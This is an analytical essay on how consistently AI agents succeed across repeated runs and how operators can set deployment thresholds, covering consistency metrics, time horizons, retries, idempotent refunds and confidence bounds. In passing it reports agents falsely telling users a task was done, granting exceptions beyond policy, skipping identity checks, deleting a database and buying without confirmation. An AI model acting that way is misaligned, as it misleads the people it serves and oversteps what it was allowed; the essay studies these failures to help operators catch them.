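The accuracy an agent needs depends on how many times it runs. In AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a post about the Princeton study, the researchers say that inconsistency would stop mattering for high-stakes autonomous work somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. If an agent handles 400 independent conversations between reviews, it has a 67% chance of no failures at 99.9% accuracy and a 99.6% chance at 99.999%.

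### Fifteen models over two years

The Princeton group tested 15 models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released between March 2024 and May 2026, from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used the 26 airline tasks left in τ-bench after the faulty ones are removed, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Each GAIA task is a question with one short factual answer, which the agent may have to find by browsing the web, reading files and running code. According to the paper, each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

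Their outcome-consistency score is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Expanding the square shows what it measures:

```
(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p)
          = 1 − 2 × (chance that two runs end differently)
```

A task scores 1 if its success rate is 0% or 100%, and 0 if its success rate is 50%. Success rates of 20% and 80% both score 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues made the score symmetrical to measure consistency separately from ability.

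This makes it hard to judge progress by the score. If a model's success rate on a task rises from 20% to 50%, its consistency score falls from 0.36 to zero, and it doesn't return to 0.36 until the success rate reaches 80%. A new generation of models with success rates in this range could therefore score no higher on consistency than the previous one, even though it repeated its successes more often.

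The study found that overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. That overall measure averages consistency with how well agents cope with disruption and predict their own failures, so its trend doesn't show whether agents repeated their successes more often. Outcome consistency on its own stayed modest, and even the newest models didn't reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents' confidence estimates and compliance with rules improved noticeably over the same period.

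The researchers suggest that results may differ between the benchmarks because τ-bench has a small, fixed set of tools, while agents in GAIA use the open web, where more can go wrong. GAIA runs also had a ten-minute limit, so a slow website could turn a success into a failure without any change in the model, which might hide some of the improvement.

### Similar consistency scores, very different success

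The group's online dashboard gives figures for individual models. The table uses three of its pages: Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, is Princeton's system for running agent tests. The first two columns of figures come from the dashboard, and the other three are calculated from those two.

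| Model | pass@1 | Consistency score | Tasks with mixed results, of 26 | Tasks passed every time, of 26 | Chance that a success repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 | 1 to 3 | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 | 12 or 13 | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 | 18 or 19 | 92% |

The paper describes five runs per task, but its published figures fit three. For example, GPT-5.5's 79.5% success rate over 26 tasks is 62 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs rounds to that percentage. With three runs, a task scores 1 if they all end the same way and one ninth otherwise, so GPT-5.5's average of 0.829 means that five tasks had mixed results. In each of those five, two of the three pairs of runs have different outcomes. The flip formula from the coding section then gives a pass^2 of 73.1%, and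 dividing that by the 79.5% success rate gives the 92% in the last column.

Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in 16 of its 78 runs, and GPT-5.5 failed in 16 of 78. Because the consistency score treats success and failure alike, it should allow a fair comparison of how much the two models' results vary. Haiku had mixed results on seven tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, a difference that could easily be chance. But GPT-5.5 passed 18 or 19 tasks on every run, while Haiku did so on at most three.

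The same runs therefore support both sides of the dispute. The newer model's successes repeat far more often, but mainly because it succeeds so much more. If an agent had the same success rate on every task, the share of its successes that repeated would also rise with that rate, from 20.5% to 79.5%. For an operator who wants work done without review, the gain in repeated success matters whatever its cause. But after two years of progress, the agent still gave mixed results on about a fifth of the tasks.

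An older leaderboard, Princeton HAL's *Consistency on GAIA*, shows a similar contrast. One unnamed agent answered 20.0% of the questions correctly and scored 0.72 for outcome consistency, while another answered 74.7% correctly and scored 0.64.

These older scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because Rabanser and colleagues have since corrected the formula. On the matching airline leaderboard, Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, every score matches a whole number of tasks divided by 26, so the old formula seems to have given the share of tasks on which every run had the same outcome. If the GAIA scores were calculated the same way and come from five runs, the weaker agent was right every time on at most about 15% of questions and the stronger one on at least 45%.

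### Smaller models

Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more between runs.

A simpler explanation is that a small model that can't do most of the tasks will fail them every time, and the scoring counts that as perfect consistency. The GAIA results by difficulty support this explanation. Some models were more consistent on harder questions, which the researchers think is probably because the models kept failing them.

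The dashboard also gives little evidence that more capable models vary their actions more from run to run. On a scale where 1 means identical sequences of actions in every run, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.613, GPT-5.2 0.754 and GPT-5.5 0.815. A fairer test would compare large and small models of the same generation on tasks that both can do.

The study has other limits. It used one harness for each benchmark, and a different one could change the results considerably, as it did for Devstral-2. With 26 airline tasks, each task counts for nearly four percentage points. Few runs per task also inflate the consistency score. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score zero, but on average it scores 0.33 with three runs and 0.2 with five, because sometimes all the runs on a task succeed or all fail by chance.

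Rabanser and colleagues also warn that running the agents at temperature zero may have made them look more reliable than they would be at a temperature chosen for accuracy. That may matter less than they fear, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that coding agents' scores were no steadier at temperature zero than at higher temperatures.

Faults in the benchmark don't explain the lack of progress. Accuracy was much higher on the 26 sound airline tasks than on the original 50, but consistency wasn't reliably better.

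### Longer tasks

More capable models also get longer jobs, and an agent that has become dependable on five-minute tasks may not be dependable on two-hour ones. *Beyond pass@1* tested this with 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. It sorted them by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours, with the same number of tasks in each group. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. In the simpler harness, success fell with length:

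| Estimated human time | Average of ten models | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-4.5 Air | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 92.9% | 94.9% | 75.8% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 92.9% | 89.9% | 47.5% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 84.8% | 78.8% | 22.2% |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% | 79.8% | 66.7% | 34.3% |

The paper describes this as a decline in reliability and defines a curve of pass^k against task length, but the figures it reports are pass@1. These still put bounds on pass^3. For GLM-4.5 Air, it must lie between 85% and 95% on the shortest tasks and between 30% and 67% on the longest, so repeated success fell even under the most favourable assumptions. For DeepSeek V3, the ranges are 80% to 93% on the shortest tasks and 51% to 80% on the longest. They meet only at about 80%, so its repeated success almost certainly fell too, although sampling error makes this less certain.

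Success on short tasks was a poor predictor of success on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B did about as well as Qwen3 30B on the shortest tasks, with a success rate of 74.7%, but on the longest tasks it succeeded 54.5% of the time, 20 points more than Qwen3 30B.

How long a task takes a person is also only a rough measure of its difficulty for an agent. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. On a measure that gives partial credit, scores for software tasks fell from 0.90 on the shortest to 0.44 on the longest, while scores for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

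Two of the paper's findings seem to suggest that stronger models become more erratic on long tasks, but the first mostly follows from the models' average scores. It is a "variance amplification factor", the variance of results on the two longer groups of tasks divided by the variance on the two shorter ones. The factor was above 2.3 for the four strongest models and below 1.3 for the rest. It measures variance across tasks, not across runs of one task, and pass-or-fail results vary most when the average is near 50%. MiniMax M2.5's average fell from 93.9% on the shorter tasks to 83.2% on the longer ones, which by itself would multiply the variance by about 2.4, close to the reported factor of 2.6.

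Two of the best models, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, also had the highest rates of what the paper calls meltdown, at 19% and 13% of their runs on the longest tasks. The paper suggests that strong models attempt ambitious plans and sometimes lose control of them. Its detector flags a run as a meltdown when the mix of tools the agent uses over a few steps becomes unusually varied. The paper leaves checking these flags against hand-labelled runs to future work, so some of the meltdowns may just be varied work on a complicated task.

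### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people take to do each task, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agents' success rate against that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

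A model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, using an older set of tasks. Claude Mythos Preview's horizons on a newer set are at least 16 hours for 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes for 80%. The 16-hour figure is a lower bound because METR doesn't consider its current tasks reliable for measuring longer horizons.

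In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a simple model of how these horizons are related. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, and can't recover from a failure. Its chance of success then halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, like the amount of a radioactive substance. If H is the 50% horizon and t the length of a task:

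```
chance of success = 2^(−t / H)

for 80% success:  0.8 = 2^(−t / H)
                  t = H × log2(1 / 0.8) = 0.32 × H
```

The 80% horizon should therefore be 32% of the 50% horizon. By the same calculation, the 99% horizon should be about 1.4% of the 50% horizon, or 14 minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

If Ord's model were right, there would be a good argument that greater capability solves the problem, because longer time horizons would directly increase repeated success. An agent would be as likely to succeed on all k independent runs of a task of length t as on a single run of a task of length k × t. Doubling its 50% horizon would roughly halve its failure rate on short tasks.

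METR's figures don't fit the prediction:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured | Measured 80% as share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | at most 19% |

Both models fail more often on short tasks than a constant hazard implies. For 27-minute tasks, Ord's constant-hazard model gives Opus 4.5 a failure rate of 6%, while METR's curve gives 20%. An operator who estimated an agent's reliability on short tasks from its 50% horizon would therefore be too optimistic.

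The two rows can't show whether the gap is closing, because if Mythos Preview's true 50% horizon were about 33 hours, its ratio would be 9%, the same as Opus 4.5's. The 80% horizon grew about sevenfold between the two models, which is substantial progress even if the change of task set accounts for some of it.

*Beyond pass@1* argues that success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts as tasks get longer, because an agent that has made one mistake tends to make more. Its own figures mostly don't support this. For Qwen3 30B, the paper treats tasks of 30 minutes to two hours as four times as long as the shortest ones, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate equal to the short-task rate to the fourth power, or 33%. The actual rate was 22.2%. But under the same rule, eight of the ten models did better than predicted. DeepSeek V3, for instance, succeeded on 84.8% of these tasks, against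 a predicted 74.5%.

A likely reason for these slower declines is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Some short tasks contain a step the agent can't do, which lowers the success rate on short tasks, and some long ones contain nothing it finds hard, which raises the rate on long tasks, so success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The agent may also be less likely to fail once it is past the early stages of a task.

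These explanations have different consequences for repeated runs, but a horizon can't be used to distinguish them because it measures success across different tasks rather than repeated success on one. A model at its 80% horizon could be like the uniform agent in the first section, with a pass^20 of about 1%, or like the split agent, with a pass^20 of 80%. *Beyond pass@1* makes much the same criticism of METR's work.

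### What would settle the dispute

The best evidence on repeated success comes from tests with many runs per task, and it doesn't show a steady trend. In Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on every run for more than three times as many tasks as Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's models, the number of such tasks fell from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then nearly tripled with GPT-6 Astra, although Astra had the lowest average success rate of the three. A newer model can evidently repeat its successes much more often without having a higher average on the same tasks, and it can also repeat them less often than its predecessor.

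The newest models from both companies repeat their successes far more often than some recent predecessors, but rising accuracy doesn't guarantee this improvement. The Princeton finding of little progress seems too pessimistic about repeated success, because its score credits repeated failure as much as repeated success. It also provides little evidence about models released since May 2026.

A better test would run successive models from one developer at least 20 times on each task, in the same harness, and report how many tasks each model passed every time, sometimes and never. To separate consistency from accuracy, the evaluator could then give the newer model harder tasks of the same kind until its average pass rate matched the older model's. If the newer model still passed more tasks every time and had fewer with mixed results, its consistency would have improved independently of its accuracy.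 If the two models had similar results, the gains on the original tasks would have come from accuracy alone, and an operator could expect mixed results to return whenever the work got harder.

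## What a failed unattended run leaves behind

If agents keep succeeding in some runs and failing in others, the harm a failure does depends on what happens next. An operator can tolerate a failure if it is caught immediately and a second attempt fixes it. A failure that looks like a success does more harm, because nobody starts to repair it.

### Failures that look like successes

Microsoft gives an invented example based on Thinkingbox's quiet-room task. The agent checks the reservation and tells the guest it has added the request, but the special-requests field on the booking is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in.

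Li and colleagues publish a real run that ended the same way. Daniel Wright, who works at the fictional bank, has been promoted and asks for write access to an internal application. The agent confirms that his new role qualifies and tries to grant the access. The access system returns an error because Daniel already has read-only access, which the agent should have revoked first. The agent then tells him it has updated his access, but it has neither done that nor opened the support ticket the task required. Daniel will discover the access problem when he tries to use the application, but perhaps nobody will notice the missing ticket.

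To see how common such endings are, Li and colleagues applied three simple checks to 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, with each check adding a condition to the one before. An operator could apply the same checks without knowing the task's correct answer.

| What the check requires | Failed runs that pass it |
|---|---|
| The agent marks the job as done and asks no further question | 84.9% |
| It also made at least one call that changes records | 80.9% |
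| The last tool response also contains no explicit error | 67.2% |

Even the strictest check catches only a third of the failures. If it accepted all 41,827 of the same models' successful runs, 56% of the runs it accepted would still be failures. That share is high partly because several of the 12 models are weak. For an agent that succeeds 65% of the time, a check that misses the same share of failures would leave about 27% of accepted runs wrong.

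Flagging every run that contains a tool error would produce too many false alarms. Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.7 tool errors per run and GPT-5.4 averaged 2.0, and many of these errors are harmless. In one successful run, a customer asked GPT-5.4 to sign them up for the retailer's membership scheme. The agent looked for an existing membership, got an error because there wasn't one, and then correctly created one.

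### How the runs failed

Li and colleagues also sorted failed runs into four categories. The table gives each category's share of a model's failures, with the average for 14 models.

| | Average | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | o3-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error without recovery | 79.9% | 96.4% | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| Wrong update | 10.3% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 27.8% |
| Incomplete resolution | 7.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
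| No update | 2.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.9% |

The first category includes failed lookups and unmet preconditions, such as Daniel's existing access. In the last category, the agent finds the right information but never attempts the change. In one run, a customer asked about a ticket for a missing parcel. The agent reported the ticket's status correctly and the customer was satisfied, but the agent never put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated, as the shop's policy required.

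Wrong updates are the hardest to notice because every tool call can succeed. In a car insurance run, Maria Rodriguez asked for more time to pay an overdue $210. The agent looked up her history and found two payment arrangements in the past 12 months, the most her customer tier allows. It granted a third anyway, marked the ticket as solved and told her the new due date. No error appeared, and Maria had no reason to complain.

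The 10.3% in the table understates how often failed runs leave wrong records behind. The program that labelled the failures gave each run one label and checked for unrecovered tool errors first, so a run with both such an error and a wrong update counts only as a tool error. When Li and colleagues compared the databases directly for 12 of the models, they found that 43% of failed runs had left changes that should not be there and 25% were missing a required change.

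The table also gives shares of failures, not of all runs. Opus 5 fails about a third of its runs, so wrong updates occur in only 0.7% of all its runs, compared with 2.9% for GPT-5.4 and 22% for o3-pro. Wrong updates account for 30% of failures in car insurance and 3.5% in hotel booking, so failures that raise no error are a bigger concern for an insurer.

In a test by Rabanser and colleagues, agents coped almost perfectly when a program made tools fail. This seems to conflict with the large share of tool errors, but the test was fairly mild. The program interfered with 20% of tool calls, and according to the published pseudocode, it then retried each of those calls up to three times with a rising chance of success, so the agent would have seen an error on only about 2% of calls. The faults were also temporary, such as timeouts and refused connections. Daniel's existing access would have blocked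 the same call however often the agent repeated it, so the agent needed a different plan. Microsoft similarly recommends, based on Thinkingbox, that agents change their plan after a failed action and verify the records before reporting success.

### Whether agents can tell that they have failed

An operator could ask the agent how sure it is and send the runs it is unsure about to a person. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by asking each agent, after it finished a task, to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 with the whole conversation in view.

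Confidence ratings can be accurate on average without helping an operator choose which runs to hold back. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and rates every run at 70 is perfectly calibrated, but its successes and failures get the same rating. To help with that choice, ratings need to be higher for successes than for failures, a property called discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by pairing every success with every failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the success has the higher rating. Ratings assigned at random would score about 0.5.

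On τ-bench's airline tasks, all the agents were badly overconfident. For most of them, holding back the least confident runs worked no better than holding back runs at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did modestly better. Confidence ratings were more informative on GAIA's question-answering tasks, where most models showed a modest ability to pick out their failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were especially good at this.

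Newer models are much better calibrated. Discrimination has also generally improved on τ-bench, though from a low base. On GAIA it has not improved, and some of the latest models do worse than their predecessors. The weak τ-bench results matter more to an operator, because those agents change bookings and pay refunds, while GAIA agents mostly look things up. However, with only 26 airline tasks, the test could easily miss a small amount of useful information in the ratings.

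Even a high discrimination score would not show that an agent can detect intermittent failures. Suppose an agent passes an easy task on all five runs, with a confidence of 90 each time, and fails a hard task on all five, with a confidence of 50 each time. Its discrimination is perfect, but it has only recognised which task is hard. An evaluator would have to compare successes and failures on the same task to find out whether confidence drops when a usually successful agent fails. Rabanser and colleagues' scoring method mixes those comparisons with comparisons between different tasks.

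### Retries with a checker that misses some failures

An independent checker may do better than the agent's own opinion, but it will rarely catch everything. Suppose a checker catches 80% of failed attempts and never rejects a successful one, and the agent can make up to three attempts. The operator uses the first result the checker accepts. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and attempts and checks are independent:

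```
r = chance that an attempt is rejected = 0.8 × (1 − p)

chance of accepting a wrong result
  with one attempt    = 0.2 × (1 − p)
  with three attempts = 0.2 × (1 − p) × (1 + r + r²)
```

The terms in the last bracket cover the first attempt, the second (which happens only after one rejection) and the third (after two).

| p | Wrong result accepted, one attempt | Wrong result accepted, three attempts | Right result accepted, three attempts | All three rejected |
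|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 2.2% | 97.8% | 0.05% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 11.4% | 85.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 26.2% | 56.2% | 17.6% |
| 0 | 20% | 48.8% | 0% | 51.2% |

Retries work well for an agent that usually succeeds. At p = 0.9, they raise the share of tasks with a correct accepted result from 90% to almost 98% and hardly change the share with a wrong one. At p = 0.3, they raise the correct share from 30% to 56%, but they also raise the wrong share from 14% to 26%.

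Retries don't make an accepted result less trustworthy. At p = 0.3, about 32% of accepted results are wrong whether the agent has one attempt or ten. But with more attempts, fewer tasks end in a rejection, which a person would hear about, and more end in accepted results, some of them wrong.

Missed failures matter even for a good agent if it runs long enough. With a perfect checker and up to three attempts a night, the invoice agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 97% chance of a month without a failed night. With a checker that catches 80% of failures, that chance falls to 51%.

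The worst case is a task the agent can't do at all, because every accepted result is wrong. GPT-6 Astra failed all 20 runs on 147 of the Thinkingbox tasks. If its true success rate on them is zero, this checker would accept about 29 wrong results with one attempt per task, and about 72 with up to three. An operator should therefore allow retries only for types of task the agent usually gets right.

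These figures assume that the checker has an 80% chance of catching each failure, independently of the others. In practice, it may consistently miss failures on certain tasks. Suppose it catches every failure on 80% of tasks and none on the other 20%. At p = 0.3, the chance of accepting a wrong result is then 14% however many attempts the agent makes, because the checker always accepts the first attempt on the tasks where it catches nothing. Real checkers probably fall between the two cases, so for this agent the figure after three attempts would be between 14% and 26%.

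The simple checks that Li and colleagues tried also caught fewer failures than the assumed 80%. If a checker caught only a third, as the strictest of those did, allowing up to three attempts would produce an accepted wrong result on 7% of tasks at p = 0.9 and 60% at p = 0.3. Reading the records back after each run should catch more. It would show that Daniel still has read-only access, but it would show that Maria's extension breaks the rules only if the checker also knows the limit on payment arrangements.

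### When a failed attempt leaves something behind

The calculations so far ignore any changes a rejected attempt leaves behind. Thinkingbox removes those changes by resetting its records before every run, but a company's order system keeps them. Runs by Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra averaged between three and four calls to tools that change records, so an attempt can easily fail after making only some of its changes.

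Suppose an agent refunds a customer $80 but doesn't close the support ticket. The checker correctly rejects the run. The second attempt starts from the same instructions, refunds another $80 and closes the ticket. If the checker tests only for a refund and a closed ticket, it accepts the result, and the customer has received $160. Wrongly rejecting a good run causes the same problem, so false rejections can cost money here, whereas they only waste time when attempts have no lasting effects.

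A single run can also produce a duplicate refund. The payment system issues the refund, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees a timeout and tries again. If 1% of confirmations get lost and the agent always repeats the call, 400 refunds will include four duplicates on average, with a 98% chance of at least one.

In the pseudocode for Rabanser and colleagues' fault tests, a call that times out never reaches the tool, so repeating it is always safe. The tests therefore don't cover calls that take effect before timing out. An agent that repeats every failed call would do well in these tests but would still pay some customers twice in real use.

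The usual engineering remedy is to make operations idempotent, so that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. In Thinkingbox, setting a booking's special request to "quiet room" a second time changes nothing, but creating a support ticket a second time leaves two tickets. Maria's extension set a new due date, which a repeat would not change, but it also raised her count of payment arrangements from two to three, and a repeat would probably raise it to four.

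An operator can make a refund safe to repeat by attaching an identifier to the request. The payment system stores the identifier, and if the same one arrives again, it returns the original result without paying a second time. The details matter when the caller is an agent:

- The harness should build the identifier from the order and the item, because a new identifier for each attempt would let the duplicate through.
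- The payment system should refuse a repeated request for a different amount, since the agent may calculate the refund differently on its second attempt.

Idempotent operations prevent duplicates but don't correct a first attempt that was wrong. To correct one, the operator needs reversible steps. A system can hold payments in a queue for an hour, or mark files as deleted and keep them for a month, so that someone who notices a mistake in time can undo it. When a step is irreversible, the agent can do its lookups and drafting first and leave that step until a checker has approved the rest.

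Undoing a run also requires a record of everything it changed. In the database comparison, 43% of the failed runs had left unintended changes, which nobody could identify from the task alone. Restoring last night's backup would remove the agent's mistakes along with every legitimate order and payment made since then.

Some consequences lie outside the operator's records. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, and the airline refused the refund because its policy didn't allow one after travel. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages. The airline could correct the chatbot's answer for later customers, but this one had already bought his ticket and travelled.

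### Staying within bounds on every run

When an action can't be undone, the operator needs to know how likely the agent is to avoid it on every run. If h is the chance that a run goes out of bounds, by doing something the operator has forbidden or never authorised, and runs are independent:

```
chance that all k runs stay within bounds = (1 − h)^k
```

This has the same form as the all-of-k success rate, but h differs from the failure rate because an agent can fail without doing anything it shouldn't, and it can complete a task while breaking a rule. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes the right booking but skips the identity check because the caller has offered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so no harm follows, but someone who had guessed the reference could have changed the booking just as easily.

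GPT-4o checked the full record of each τ-bench run for rule-breaking: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and exceptions made under pressure from the customer. The most recent frontier models broke the rules markedly less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models, and high-severity violations were rare.

The labels make the severity results look somewhat milder than they are. GPT-4o scored each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions defined scores of 6 to 8 as high severity, such as exposed personal data or damaged records. But when Rabanser and colleagues calculated their harm score, they counted errors up to 5.5 as low severity and errors up to 8 as medium. The violations they found were mostly low to moderate, but these may include some that most companies would consider serious. The researchers also acknowledge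 that a language model's judgements are not fully reliable.

Their combined safety measure multiplies the chance of a violation by its average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 10% of runs would have the same safety score as one that commits a high-severity violation in 2.5% of runs, because both have a risk of 0.025. Over 30 independent runs, the first agent would cause no severe violations, while the second would have a 53% chance of causing at least one. To estimate the chance of severe harm, an operator needs h for severe violations alone and the number of runs.

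Nobody can calculate h for the best-known incidents. Replit's agent deleted a database, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without getting the user's confirmation. These cases show that such actions happen in real use, but calculating how often would also require the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that systematic testing could have revealed both weaknesses before release. For Replit, they suggest analysing how severe the errors are and checking whether the ban on deleting the database still holds when the instructions are reworded. Both seem worth doing, but a small test can easily miss a rare action. If an agent takes a forbidden action once in 1,000 runs, a test with five runs on each of 26 tasks has only a 12% chance of showing it. At that rate, an agent that handles 400 conversations between reviews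 has a 33% chance of taking such an action before the next review.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of no unsanctioned actions would be 43% over 10 runs and 8% over 30. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The rate in ordinary office work could be very different, since it depends on the agent's task, tools and permissions.

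Permissions are the part an operator controls most directly. Replit's assistant was told not to delete the database but was able to, so whether it did depended on the model's behaviour on each run. If the agent's account can't delete the database and the agent can't change its own permissions, more runs don't make a deletion more likely.

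## Setting a deployment threshold from repeated runs

Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but an operator still has to decide which work the agent may do without review. Repeated test runs can support that decision if the operator makes it separately for each type of task and accounts for the uncertainty of a small number of runs.

One workable procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the work into task types that a person or a simple program can recognise before a run starts. Requests that fit none of the types go to a person.
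2. For each type, count the runs that will take effect before the next review. This number is k. If nobody can undo a mistake, count the runs over a longer period, such as a year.
3. State how much failure is tolerable, either as a chance of any failure in k runs or as an average number of failures, and convert it into a required success rate.
4. Fix the number of test runs in advance, then test the agent on each type.
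5. Calculate a lower confidence bound on the success rate for each type, and leave the agent unattended only where the bound meets the requirement.

The third step uses one of two formulas:

```
95% chance of no failures in k runs:    required p = 0.95^(1/k)
at most f failures in k runs on average: required p = 1 − f/k
```

If the harm can be put in money, f is the tolerable loss divided by the cost of one failure.

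The lower bound in the last step is the lowest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the test. At 95% confidence, an agent whose true rate equalled the bound would do as well as the tested agent, or better, only 5% of the time. For c successes in n independent runs, the bound is the value of p that solves:

```
chance of c or more successes in n runs, given p = 0.05
```

Statistical software calls this the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, bound.

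Suppose a shop reviews its agent's work once a week. Each week, it can tolerate an average of ten wrong address changes out of 200 and one wrong refund out of 40. Nobody can restore a deleted account, so the shop wants a 95% chance of no wrong deletions in a year. At five deletions a week, k is 260.

| Task type | Required success rate | Test result | Observed rate | 95% lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
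| Address changes | 95% | 294 of 300 | 98% | 96.1% | Unattended |
| Refunds | 97.5% | 198 of 200 | 99% | 96.9% | Keep reviewing |
| Account deletions | 99.98% | 300 of 300 | 100% | 99.0% | Keep reviewing |

The agent did worst on address changes, but they are the only type of task it can handle unattended. It made no mistakes on deletions in the test, but its true failure rate on them could still be as high as 1%, about 50 times what the shop can accept.

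The observed success rate for refunds is above the required 97.5%, but an agent with a true rate of exactly 97.5% would do this well or better about 12% of the time. A new test of 400 runs with four failures would give a lower bound of 97.7%, which would meet the requirement. The shop shouldn't add runs to the first test and stop as soon as the bound passes, because that gives an inadequate agent several chances to pass by luck.

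*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends a similar rule for software work. The operator widens an agent's authority within one class of actions at a time, and evidence from one class doesn't count towards another. In the shop's case, 294 correct address changes would be no reason to trust the agent with deletions.

### Ten nightly jobs

Suppose an agent runs ten jobs every night, and succeeds 99% of the time on nine of them and 70% on the tenth. Its average success rate is 96.1%, so it would meet a threshold of 95% for the average.

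Over 30 nights, the expected number of failures is 11.7, with 2.7 from the nine good jobs combined and 9 from the tenth. Having a person take over the tenth job would cut the agent's failures by 77%, while making the other nine perfect would cut them by only 23%. The operator can calculate the total from the average rate, but also needs the worst-task rate to see where to act.

How often each job runs also matters. If the tenth job ran once a month instead of every night, it would cause 0.3 failures a month, far fewer than the other nine jobs together. An operator who looked only at the worst-task rate would then put too much effort into the tenth job, unless its failures did unusual harm.

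Even without the worst job, the other nine will probably have at least one failure in a month. Each has a 74% chance of a month without failures, but the chance that all nine do is only 7%. For a 95% chance that none of them fails during the month, each job would need a success rate of about 99.98%.

A small test could also miss the bad job. With five test runs per job, the bad job has a 17% chance of passing all of them, compared with less than one in a thousand with 20 runs.

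### What a clean test proves

If an agent's failure rate is h, its chance of getting through n independent test runs without a failure is (1 − h)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves open:

```
95% upper bound on h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

For more than about 20 runs, the bound is close to 3/n. The last column of the table gives the chance that the agent completes 100 unattended runs without a failure if its true failure rate equals the bound.

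| Clean test runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Chance of 100 clean runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | practically zero |
| 20 | 14% | under 0.0001% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 74% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 95% |

Completing as many test runs without a failure as the agent will later do unattended is therefore weak evidence that the unattended runs will all succeed. After 100 clean test runs, the agent's chance of another 100 could still be as low as 5%. To show a 95% chance that every unattended run will succeed, an operator needs about 58 clean test runs for each unattended run. That comes to about 1,750 test runs for a nightly job that someone checks once a month, and 23,400 for an agent that handles 400 conversations between reviews. For an 80% chance, about 13 clean test runs per unattended run are enough.

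The usual standard error is not useful when every run succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the formula then gives an error of zero, because it treats the observed success rate as the true one. A result reported as "100%, plus or minus 0" may be based on as few as five runs.

Requiring a test with no failures also excludes some agents that are good enough. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs has a failure rate five times lower than it needs for a 95% chance of 100 clean runs, but it has only a 56% chance of completing 5,840 test runs without a failure. A planned test of about 9,250 runs with one failure allowed meets the same standard of proof and raises this agent's chance of passing to 76%.

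### What counts as another test run

Three hundred runs of one invoice are not worth as much as one run of each of 300 invoices. Milletarì and Kundu separate the uncertainty in an average success rate into two parts. For M tasks with N runs each:

```
variance of the average =
    (variance of p between tasks) / M
  + (average of p(1 − p)) / (N × M)
```

More runs of the same tasks shrink only the second part, which is why the average stayed so uncertain in their 20-task simulation.

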